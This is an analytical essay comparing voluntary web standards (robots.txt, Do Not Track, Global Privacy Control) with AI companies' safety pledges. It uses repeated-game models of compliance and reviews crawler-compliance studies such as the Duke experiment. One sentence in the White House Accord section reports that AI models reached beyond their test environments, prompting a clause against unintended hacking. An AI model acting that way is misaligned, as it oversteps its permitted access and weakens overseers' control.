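# What unenforced web protocols predict about voluntary AI safety commitments

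## Honor-system standards on the web and safety pledges in AI

An honor-system standard is a published rule with no built-in penalty or technical barrier, so it relies on the goodwill of those it addresses. Website owners use one such standard, robots.txt, to ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages. People who browse the web have used two others, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, to ask sites not to track them or sell their data. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made similar promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish what they find and, in some cases, hold a model back. No law required these promises when the companies made them, and the promises themselves include no penalty for breaking them.

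### robots.txt

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, following links from one page to the next. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI companies use them to collect text for training models. A site owner who wants to keep crawlers away from some pages puts a plain-text file with the name robots.txt at the top level of the site. A complete file for an invented site can be five lines long:

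```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/final.html
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

*Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the current specification by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out how a crawler should read these lines. Each "User-agent" line starts a group of rules and names the crawler they apply to. The asterisk stands for every crawler that has no group of its own. So the first three lines form one group, and the last two form another.

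A crawler first looks for its own name. ExampleBot finds its name in the fourth line and follows only that group. The rule "Disallow: /" covers every address on the site, because every address begins with a slash, so ExampleBot should not fetch any page. Any other crawler uses the asterisk group and compares the address it wants with each rule, starting from the first character. The longest matching rule applies. The page /drafts/notes.html matches only "Disallow: /drafts/", so the crawler should not fetch it. The page /drafts/final.html matches both rules, but the crawler may fetch it because the "Allow" rule matches eighteen characters and the "Disallow" rule matches eight. The crawler may also fetch any address that matches no rule, such as /about.html.

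If the server responds that the robots.txt file does not exist, a crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server is failing, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. After a long outage (Koster and colleagues suggest 30 days), it may act as if there were no file. A crawler should not rely on a stored copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so a compliant crawler should pick up rule changes within about a day.

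The specification often uses a capitalized "MUST", but its rules are weaker than that word suggests. Koster and colleagues describe them as rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and add that they "are not a form of access authorization". The server will still send /drafts/notes.html to any program that requests it. The crawler also picks its own name, which the protocol cannot check, so if ExampleBot went by another name, the fourth and fifth lines would no longer apply to it. The file also has a small drawback for the owner, because anyone can read it and learn which addresses the owner would rather keep private. For pages that need protection, Koster and colleagues recommend access control, such as a login.

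Illyes recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that Martijn Koster, a webmaster, came up with the protocol in 1994, when crawlers were overwhelming his site. It worked as an informal standard for more than twenty years before becoming a formal proposed standard in 2022.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

When a browser requests a page, it also sends headers, which are lines of technical information such as the browser type and the user's preferred language. Do Not Track is a header, `DNT: 1`, that indicates only that the user has turned on an objection to tracking. Unlike robots.txt, it does not specify paths or name recipients. Global Privacy Control is a later signal of the same form, `Sec-GPC: 1`. Its designers based it on Do Not Track, according to *AI-Control* (Gahnberg, 2024), a paper for a workshop on ways to let authors opt out of AI training.

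Gahnberg points out that websites use robots.txt to state wishes that visiting programs are supposed to respect, while visitors use the two browser signals to state wishes that websites are supposed to respect.

He also distinguishes between the rule for communicating a demand and the rule about what the other side must then do, or, more plainly, between signal and duty. A signal is a machine-readable message that states a wish, such as a line in robots.txt or a browser header. A duty is what the recipient of the signal, or a company that has made a pledge, is supposed to do. In robots.txt the two are closely linked, since a "Disallow" line gives an address and the duty is not to fetch it. The duty covers only fetching, and the specification has no rule about what a company may do with a page once it has the text.

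A one-bit signal cannot specify what a website must do in response, so somebody has to define that duty elsewhere. The people working on Do Not Track tried to define it in a separate document but never agreed on what "tracking" meant, which is a large part of why few websites honored the header. The designers of Global Privacy Control left the duty to legislation. They defined the signal as a person's assertion of whatever rights the law already gives them against the sale or sharing of their data. They particularly had in mind the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets users refuse the sale of their personal information.

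### Safety pledges

A safety pledge is a public promise by an AI company about testing, security, disclosure or restraint that no law required when it was made. Some companies have made such promises to a government, some have published their own internal safety policies, called safety frameworks, and some have signed joint declarations in which governments also make promises.

The first large set of promises to a government came in 2023, when the Biden White House secured eight commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, go through them one by one. Companies promised to

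- red-team their models, that is, have people inside and outside the company attack them in search of dangerous behavior;
- share information about risks with governments and with one another;
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all a thief would need to run it;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated content;
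- publish their models' capabilities, limits and safety evaluations;
- do research on risks to society;
- put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

In July 2023, when the first seven companies signed, the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company behind the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without the commitments applying to it. In September, when eight more companies joined, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect. Wang and colleagues note that the White House created no mechanism to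 monitor whether they did. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

The next set came out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) is a statement by the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, and it does not bind companies. In a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks that define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Of all the promises governments have obtained, this one could most plainly require a company to give up a product.

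The most recent promise to a government is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general.) Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

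The companies also agreed to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. That wording came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. The accord creates no new legal requirement, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump described the accord to reporters as "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

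Dates for some of this were set in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that a White House task force met the companies and set a deadline for appointing the auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives that deadline as December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. Both reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, the September signatory; Elon Musk runs both companies.

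A safety framework is a company's own written policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models, and no other party is bound by it or has agreed to it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The commitments in these documents are mostly conditional. The company names a capability, such as giving a novice real help toward a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the capability, the company commits to tighter security and stricter limits on use before going further. The company can also revise its framework, and all three have done so.

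Joint declarations differ from both because governments sign them as parties and make promises of their own. The current example is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted. In the full text, published in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They only "acknowledge" the risk that safeguards will be stripped from models whose weights are public. Policy makers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) observes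 in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and the United States and China did not sign it.

The list of signatories differs slightly between copies of the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and leaves the list open. The Dutch copy, from a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the same sentence in the Canadian copy omits it.

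The table below lists the companies that signed each pledge with more than one signatory. For Seoul it includes the original sixteen, and for Paris it follows the Canadian list.

| Pledge | Companies that signed |
|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | July 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection. September 2023: Nvidia, Cohere, IBM, Adobe, Salesforce, Palantir, Stability AI, Scale AI. July 2024: Apple |
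| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral AI, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Samsung, Naver, G42, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn, Sakana AI |

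Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every row. Google and Meta signed both White House documents and stayed out of the Paris Call.

### The question, and the evidence from the web

Some of these promises are easy to keep, such as publishing what a new model can do, which a company will happily do to attract customers. Others could be much harder to keep, if they require spending on security that no customer sees or delaying a release while a competitor goes ahead. Which of these promises should we expect companies to keep when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and what would make the promises binding? "Binding" here has a stricter sense than Trump's, meaning that breaking a norm brings a penalty or a loss of access that the rule-breaker cannot waive.

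The oldest of the AI safety pledges dates from 2023, and the White House Accord is about ten weeks old. In August 2023, weeks after the first White House commitments, Linda Griffin, a vice president at Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, compared them to thirty years of technology companies writing their own rules. Her opinion piece, *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (Griffin, 2023), called the commitments a "handshake agreement" that the companies would very likely break, but did not examine particular cases.

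Web standards provide a long record of specific cases. Site owners have published robots.txt files since the 1990s, through several changes in who runs crawlers and why. Outsiders can also observe much of the behavior these standards cover, whereas they cannot observe an AI company's model-weight security in the same way. A web server can log every request it receives, so a site owner can compare what a crawler fetched with what the file allowed. A researcher can send a privacy signal to a website and observe how the site responds.

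Some companies have also been involved in both the web standards and the AI pledges. The robots.txt specification lists four authors, three of them with Google addresses, and Google has signed three of the four pledges in the table. Microsoft has also signed three, and it set off one of the main disputes over Do Not Track by deciding to turn the signal on by default in its browser. OpenAI and Anthropic run the crawlers GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which site owners now name in robots.txt.

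## When it pays to keep a voluntary rule

Nobody punishes a company for ignoring the Internet Protocol, the standard format computers use to address and pass on data. Companies follow it anyway, because a machine that used another format could not reach the rest of the network. The robots.txt standard is also voluntary, but a crawler that ignores it collects more pages than one that obeys it.

### Coordination and collaboration

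The Internet Protocol solves a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from following the same rule and nobody gains from leaving it. robots.txt addresses a collaboration problem, in which everyone gains if all comply, but at least one party gains more by defecting, or breaking the rule while others keep it.

Gahnberg applied this distinction to opt-outs from AI training in his workshop paper. He draws on Abbott and Snidal's working paper *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2000), which traces the two problems to two kinds of externality, an effect that one party's conduct has on another. Ordinary externalities, such as pollution, create a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting but both end up worse off if both defect than if neither does. Network externalities create a coordination problem, because each new user makes the network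 more valuable to the others and the parties mainly have to settle on one format. Snidal had already complained in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) that scholars treated the prisoner's dilemma as if it were the only problem of cooperation.

In *Coordination and collaboration*, an article on agreements between states, Stein (1982) argues that coordination enforces itself through conventions, while collaboration needs some way to detect cheating and secure compliance. He calls an agreement self-enforcing only if a party that leaves would lose immediately because of its own departure, without anyone retaliating. He contrasts this with the economist Lester Telser's looser sense, in which parties keep an agreement because cheating may bring losses later, when the others respond. A rule for a collaboration problem can be self-enforcing only in Telser's sense.

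An AI training opt-out involves both coordination and collaboration. Choosing a format is coordination, because authors and companies that mean to respect opt-outs both need one that crawlers can read. Obeying an opt-out is collaboration, because the text is valuable to whoever trains on it. Gahnberg treats defection here as a calculation of gains and losses. A company will probably take the content if it is worth more than the reputation the company stands to lose, and the company loses no reputation if nobody notices. He also points out that AI companies may want a common format only because they fear legal penalties for missing an opt-out.

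In practice, coordination and incentives affect each other, since an ambiguous signal gives a reluctant company an excuse to ignore it. Coordination was still unfinished at the end of 2025, when *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) surveyed the competing ways to signal an opt-out and their terms for different kinds of use. Agreement on a format would help, but companies would still have an incentive to take the text despite an opt-out.

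### The repeated game

Companies face the same rule over and over, and this can make compliance pay even without an authority to punish anyone. Suppose two companies decide in each round whether to comply, and let

- R be what a company earns in a round when all comply;
- T be what it earns in a round when it defects alone;
- P be what it earns in a round once cooperation has collapsed;
- p be the chance per round that the other company detects a breach;
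- δ (delta) be the weight the company puts on the next round compared with this one, somewhere between 0 and 1.

In a collaboration problem, a company gains more from breaking the rule while the other complies (T) than from mutual compliance (R), and more from mutual compliance than from mutual defection (P). Both companies comply until one detects a breach, and then both defect for good.

A company that always complies earns R now, R in the next round at weight δ, R in the round after at weight δ², and so on:

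R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A company that defects once earns T now. With probability p the other side notices, and the company earns P in every later round. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and it returns to earning R. Its expected total is

T + δ[pP + (1 − p)R]/(1 − δ)

Complying pays when the first total is at least as large as the second. Subtracting δR/(1 − δ) from both leaves R on one side and T − δp(R − P)/(1 − δ) on the other, so the condition becomes

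p(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

The right-hand side is the gain from one breach. On the left, R − P is the loss per round if cooperation collapses, p is the chance of triggering that collapse, and δ/(1 − δ) adds up all the future rounds at their present value. Dividing by p(R − P) gives the usual form:

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R) / (p(R − P))

A company that plans to defect in every round until someone catches it faces exactly the same threshold.

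Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves this condition in different notation, with a version checked in the proof assistant Lean. Dasdan also proves that if the other players cannot push a defector's payoff below P, no other response based on the public record can sustain full, permanent cooperation where the threat of permanent collapse fails.

With R = 3 and P = 1, the thresholds are:

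| Payoff from defecting alone (T) | Chance of detection (p) | (T − R) / (p(R − P)) | Lowest δ at which complying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.80 |

For a company with δ = 0.5 and T = 4, complying forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. If detection is certain, one breach is worth 4 now and a combined 1 over all later rounds, for a total of 5, so the company complies. If the other side catches only a quarter of breaches, the later rounds are worth 2.5 on average and the total is 6.5, so the company defects, although neither its patience nor the profit from a breach has changed.

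Even a δ of 0.80 is not much patience for an established business. If a round lasts a year and the company discounts future income at 10% a year, δ is about 0.91, and with T = 5 the rule survives as long as others catch at least one breach in ten. But δ also depends on the chance that there will be another round. If the company thinks there is an even chance each year that the contest will end, its δ falls to about 0.45. With T = 5, even certain detection would then fail to deter it, since the threshold for p = 1 is 0.50.

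Stein doubted that repetition would do much for cooperation between states, because states can disappear and so treat the game as finite, and because the stakes are often so high that fear of exploitation leads them to defect. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) raises a similar possibility that, if AI progress is very fast, development may be closer to a single round than to a long series.

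### A fine instead of a future

Now drop the future entirely and suppose that a company caught defecting pays a fine f. Complying earns R and defecting earns T − pf on average, so complying pays when

pf ≥ T − R

With T = 5 and p = 0.25, the fine must be at least 8 to offset the gain of 2 from a breach, because the company is fined for only one breach in four. A fine of 3 is too small because it averages only 0.75 per breach.

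A fine and the threat of collapse can also work together. If a detected violation leads to both, a company does at least as well by complying when p[f + (R − P)δ/(1 − δ)] ≥ T − R. For a company with δ = 0.5, T = 5 and p = 0.25, adding the threat of collapse lowers the necessary fine from 8 to 6.

The fine has the practical advantage of falling only on the defector. In the repeated game, the company that was cheated has to stop cooperating too, and loses R − P per round for as long as the punishment lasts, so it may well prefer to overlook the breach. Irwin's 2008 review, *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, lists among the things that promote cooperation a way for cooperators to punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation.

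Penalties need not start high. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) works through a prisoner's dilemma with jail terms, in which a player who defects serves one year less, whatever the other player does. An institution then adds jail time that grows with each player's number of violations. Once the extra time exceeds one year, players no longer gain by defecting, and in that sense the paper can aptly call the result a coordination game. The record of violations can also fade, so a first mistake does not count against a player forever.

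### Competitive pressure

The calculations above assume that each company expects the other to comply. A company that doubts this must also consider S, what it earns in a round when it complies and its rival defects. The competitive pressure is P − S, the loss a company expects if it keeps a rule that its rival breaks.

Askell and colleagues include this outcome in their payoff table for AI companies, together with the probability that the other company will cooperate. Call that probability q. In a single round, the expected gain from breaking the rule is

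q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)

and a fine has to outweigh all of it. Suppose that T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 as before, but that complying alone is very costly, with S = −3. A company that gives its rival an even chance of complying gains 3 on average by breaking the rule, where a company sure of its rival's compliance gains 2. With p = 0.25, the necessary fine rises from 8 to 12.

Competitive pressure can also lead companies to break a rule that none of them wants to break. Suppose T is 2, so that a company earns less by defecting alone than when all comply, and S is 0. A company that thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to comply should still break the rule, purely to avoid being the only one that keeps it. Askell and colleagues note that trust and distrust both reinforce themselves, so a company that visibly loses confidence in another gives the other reason to lose confidence in it.

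*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for this. Participants played in pairs, choosing "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it carried a growing risk of a setback if the player won or tied. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, though the statistical support for this was weaker.

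These findings were exploratory. The experimenters had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely and that risk-tolerant people would play less safely, but the data supported neither prediction. The participants were also individuals playing a short game, not companies with boards and safety teams. Still, one would expect this pattern if people break rules partly because they see others breaking them.

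### What the model leaves out

The companies in the model care only about their payoffs. Askell and colleagues assume the same for much of their analysis but say that they do not find it plausible. Companies consist of people, some of whom care what their products do to others, and employees at technology companies have protested over such effects. Conscience and discontented staff lower T even if no outsider learns of the breach, because the staff already know. With T = 5 and R = 3, lowering T by 2 in this way would be enough for a company to keep the rule without any fine or detection. This is why Askell and colleagues treat the profit-only company as a kind of worst case. They also warn that treating companies as if they care only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

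The game also leaves out reputation with third parties. Customers, investors and regulators can raise the payoff for complying or lower the payoff for defecting. Gahnberg gives the example of Fairtrade labels, which let a business charge more for a product because it meets a standard. The premium depends on monitoring, since customers must be able to tell businesses that comply from those that only claim to.

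Cooperation is harder to sustain with more players because Dasdan's condition must hold for each one separately. A single company with a low δ or an unusually large gain from defecting is enough to make full cooperation fail. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models frontier labs (companies developing AI models at or near the highest capability of the time) as competitors for a commercial prize who share a risk of catastrophe. With one set of illustrative numbers, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 5.0% when there are two labs, 8.3% when there are three and 10.6% when there are four. Each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it adds, and every extra lab is another rival for the prize. Three labs acting together would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

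Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to a common pace would not hold. But each lab in that model picks one pace for the whole race, so no lab can punish another by speeding up later. Cooperation in the repeated game depends on that kind of punishment. The rise with the number of labs also depends on the assumption that total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are.

Finally, the model has no false alarms. If a company that complied sometimes appears to have broken the rule, permanent punishment will eventually end cooperation even when everyone is complying. Punishing for only one round would let cooperation resume, but it deters less. With T = 4, the threshold for δ rises from 0.33 to 0.50 if detection is certain, and no δ is high enough if p = 0.25.

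### Five conditions

The calculations point to five conditions under which a voluntary rule should hold among companies that compete:

1. Compliance is cheap relative to the gain from defection. In the model, T − R is small: a company that complies gives up little of what it could have gained by defecting. If T − R is zero or negative, a company that expects others to comply has no reason to defect.

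2. The rule defines the duty. R and T describe different conduct, and the companies need to agree on where one ends and the other begins. Askell and colleagues observe that an unclear agreement may leave no bright line between defection and compliance for others to respond to. A company can then defect and deny it, or lose its reputation over something it never promised.

3. Breaches are visible to someone outside the company. This is p, and it multiplies every outside penalty in the model. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

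4. Someone will penalize breaches. The penalty can be a fine, the loss of future cooperation or exclusion from something the company needs. People seem to find this harder to arrange than the rule itself. In an experiment on managing a shared resource, reported in *Learning from regulatory failure*, 96% of groups made a conservation agreement, but only about a third set up penalties for breaking it. Groups with penalties cooperated better, though the groups chose for themselves whether to have them, so they may have differed in other ways. Askell and colleagues point to a similar contrast between two American industries. The nuclear power industry's self-regulation has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator monitors the nuclear program and can impose meaningful sanctions.

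5. Leaving or rewriting the rule is costly. Suppose a company can withdraw openly at a cost e and then do what the rule forbade. It earns T − e, so it stays only if e is at least T − R, however large the fine for members may be. With T = 5, R = 3 and free exit, a fine of 8 deters nobody. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal to govern AI laboratories by contract, concedes that a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. Rewriting can be easier still when the company is the rule's only author. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes AI developers as writing their own commitments, choosing the criteria and interpreting the results.

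If the first condition fails, keeping the rule depends more on the other four. The model multiplies the chance of detecting a breach by the penalty, so neither has any effect if the other is zero. A bigger penalty can in principle make up for a low chance of detection, but the penalty needed rises quickly as detection falls. With T = 5 and one breach in a hundred detected, the fine would have to be 200.

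## What crawlers do when robots.txt tells them to stay out

For most of its history, robots.txt met the first of these conditions, because crawler operators lost very little by obeying it. When Martijn Koster proposed the file in 1994, so few people wrote crawlers that he could consult most of them on a single mailing list. The resulting document recorded their agreement and warned that nobody would enforce it. Many of the pages that site owners wanted to close, such as temporary files or scripts that could generate new addresses forever, were no use to a crawler anyway.

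The search engines that came later had a commercial reason to comply. Sites let them copy pages and got visitors in return. Few owners wanted to lose those visitors, so they seldom blocked the pages an engine most wanted. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites an early study of more than 7,500 sites, which found that robots.txt files admitted popular search crawlers, such as Google's and Yahoo's, more often than others. An engine that ignored the file would have gained some marginal pages and given site owners a reason to shut it out. In the model's terms, T − R was small. The 2022 robots.txt standard left compliance voluntary.

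### How AI weakened the exchange

An AI company that trains a model on a page can profit from it for years, and the site gets no visitor in return. AI answers may also reduce how many visitors sites get from search. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults, including 68,879 Google searches. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for sites to charge AI agents, summarizes the results. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary in only 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15%. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and Google may show them for questions that need fewer clicks anyway.

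Site owners responded with stricter robots.txt files. Longpre and colleagues audited the websites behind widely used training datasets in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). In April 2023, hardly any of these sites restricted AI crawlers. A year later, according to *terms.txt*, restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text) in those datasets and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites.

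*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. Restrictions surged after OpenAI announced the names of its crawlers in August 2023. Around 12–14% of the most popular sites eventually banned at least one AI crawler completely, as did 8–10% of the rest. *State of Web Access 2026* (Zyte, 2026) reports that 12.7% of top sites disallow AI crawlers by name, so the surge may have levelled off, although Zyte used a different sample.

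Liu and colleagues also counted 484 sites that had removed explicit rules against GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, by October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Stack Exchange, and some of those deals required ChatGPT to link to the publisher's pages. These publishers had negotiated a new exchange to replace the old one. OpenAI had also paid for text that its crawler could have fetched for free by ignoring robots.txt, so it evidently saw some disadvantage in doing that. Publishers and artists had by then filed dozens of copyright lawsuits against AI companies, and a license also protects against such suits.

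Other sites still want crawlers to visit. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies in October 2026. Only 3 blocked a crawler that feeds AI search, while 18 blocked one that collects training data. The researchers run a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, but their result fits the idea that sites allow crawling in exchange for visitors, since AI search can still send a customer and training cannot. Blocking may also reduce a site's readership. According to the advertising trade site PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

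### The Duke experiment

Researchers at Duke University ran the first large controlled test of whether crawlers obey these files. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, collected 40 days of logs from 36 websites that the university runs and studied 130 bots that declared a name. (A bot is any automated visitor, including a crawler.) On one busy site they tried four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each:

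- The baseline was the university's usual file, which closed only three minor paths.
- The crawl-delay file asked every bot to wait 30 seconds between requests. Crawl delay is not part of the official protocol, but many sites use it.
- The restricted-path file let most bots fetch only addresses under /page-data/, a part of the site that scrapers often visited.
- The full ban closed the whole site to most bots.

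At the university's request, the last two files gave eight bots nearly the same access as before. Most of these were search crawlers, such as Googlebot and Bing's bingbot.

Kim and colleagues gave each bot a compliance ratio between 0 and 1, calculated differently for each robots.txt file. For the crawl delay, they grouped requests that shared a declared name, a network and an anonymized IP address. The ratio was the share of gaps between consecutive requests that lasted at least 30 seconds, and a visitor that came only once scored 1. For the restricted path, the ratio was the share of a bot's requests that went to /page-data/ or to robots.txt, which bots may always read. For the full ban, only requests for robots.txt counted as compliant. Under the ban, a bot that reads robots.txt once and leaves scores 1, one that reads it once and then takes nine pages scores 0.1, and one that takes pages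 without reading it scores 0.

The average ratios were 0.618 for the crawl delay, 0.314 for the restricted path and 0.261 for the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. But the averages conceal large differences between bots, including bots from companies that had all publicly promised to respect robots.txt:

| Bot | Operator | Promise to obey, according to Kim and colleagues | Crawl delay | Restricted path | Full ban |
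|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 0.973 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 0.841 | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
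| HeadlessChrome | Anyone | Unknown | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |

ChatGPT-User fetches a page when it is needed to answer someone's question to ChatGPT. PerplexityBot belongs to an AI search company, and Bytespider belongs to the owner of TikTok. HeadlessChrome is the Chrome browser run by a program without a visible window, which is a common way to scrape a site without identifying the scraper.

### Does compliance fall as the cost rises?

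The three averages look like good evidence for the first condition, since bots complied less when complying meant giving up more, but the averages alone are not enough to interpret the experiment.

Many bots met the 30-second crawl delay without slowing down, because a bot that fetches one page an hour complies whether or not it has read robots.txt. Apple now states that Applebot does not follow crawl-delay rules, yet it scored 0.841.

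Kim and colleagues also compared each bot with its own behavior under the baseline file. The crawl delay, the mildest restriction, led to a statistically significant increase in compliance for six bots. The restricted path and the full ban each did so for twelve.

The gap between the restricted path and the full ban also depends on the averaging method. Kim and colleagues weighted bots by their number of requests. If their nine categories of bot count equally instead, the averages are 0.67 for the crawl delay and 0.38 for both the restricted path and the full ban. Search engine crawlers and a miscellaneous group called "Other" made 59% of the requests behind the full-ban figures. Kim and colleagues do not say whether these averages leave out the eight exempt bots. If the averages include them, some legitimate visits by search engines count as violations.

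A company also does not necessarily lose more by following a stricter rule. The bots that Kim and colleagues class as AI data scrapers, which mostly collect training text, scored 0.560 for the crawl delay, 0.352 for the restricted path and 0.771 for the full ban. A company that collects billions of pages loses almost nothing by skipping one university website. The company cares how much a page is worth to it and whether another page would do instead, and the experiment varied neither.

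Some bots broke the rules without having read them. Nine of 34 bots never fetched robots.txt during the crawl-delay test, and 15 of 47 never fetched it in each of the two stricter tests. On three other sites, where the files did not change, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked robots.txt at least once a week. The specification says a crawler should not rely on a copy older than a day, so checking less often is also a failure to comply, but it may result more from neglect than from a decision that the pages are worth taking.

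### Applebot's own rule and bots under false names

Applebot's score of 0.043 under the full ban is consistent with a rule Apple had published. If a robots.txt file mentions Googlebot but not Applebot, Applebot follows the instructions for Googlebot. A copy of Apple's documentation from April 2024 already contains this rule, so Apple did not invent it after the experiment. The restricted-path and full-ban files both let Googlebot in by name and did not mention Applebot, so Apple's rule allowed Applebot to go almost anywhere. The official protocol required it to follow the asterisk group and stay out. Apple therefore followed its own rule while violating the standard, a conflict that the second condition, a defined duty, is supposed to prevent.

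A score can also be wrong because logs record whatever name a bot gives, even a false one. Pretending to be Googlebot is especially useful, because many sites give Googlebot more access than other bots. If a bot using a false name ignores robots.txt, the violation is wrongly counted against the company it impersonated.

Kim and colleagues checked which network each request came from to find requests made under a false name. A real company's traffic tends to come almost entirely from one network. For example, 99.76% of the requests in GPTBot's name came from a Microsoft network. When at least 90% of a bot's traffic came from one network, they treated requests from other networks as probably false. They found such requests for 18 bots, but only in small numbers. Googlebot had 33 out of 9,103, and Baiduspider, the Chinese search engine Baidu's crawler, had 381 out of 15,132. So few false requests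 could explain a ratio of 0.96 but not one of 0.03. Other sites may well see more of them, because the university filters out some suspicious bots before they reach the logs.

### The San Diego test

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of California San Diego, ran a smaller test that is easier to interpret. They built two websites with basic text and images and watched them from September 2024 to March 2025. One site banned all crawlers with an asterisk rule, and the other banned AI crawlers by listing each name. To guard against impostors, the researchers compared visitors' internet addresses with those the companies published. If a company published none, they used addresses other people had reported for the same crawler.

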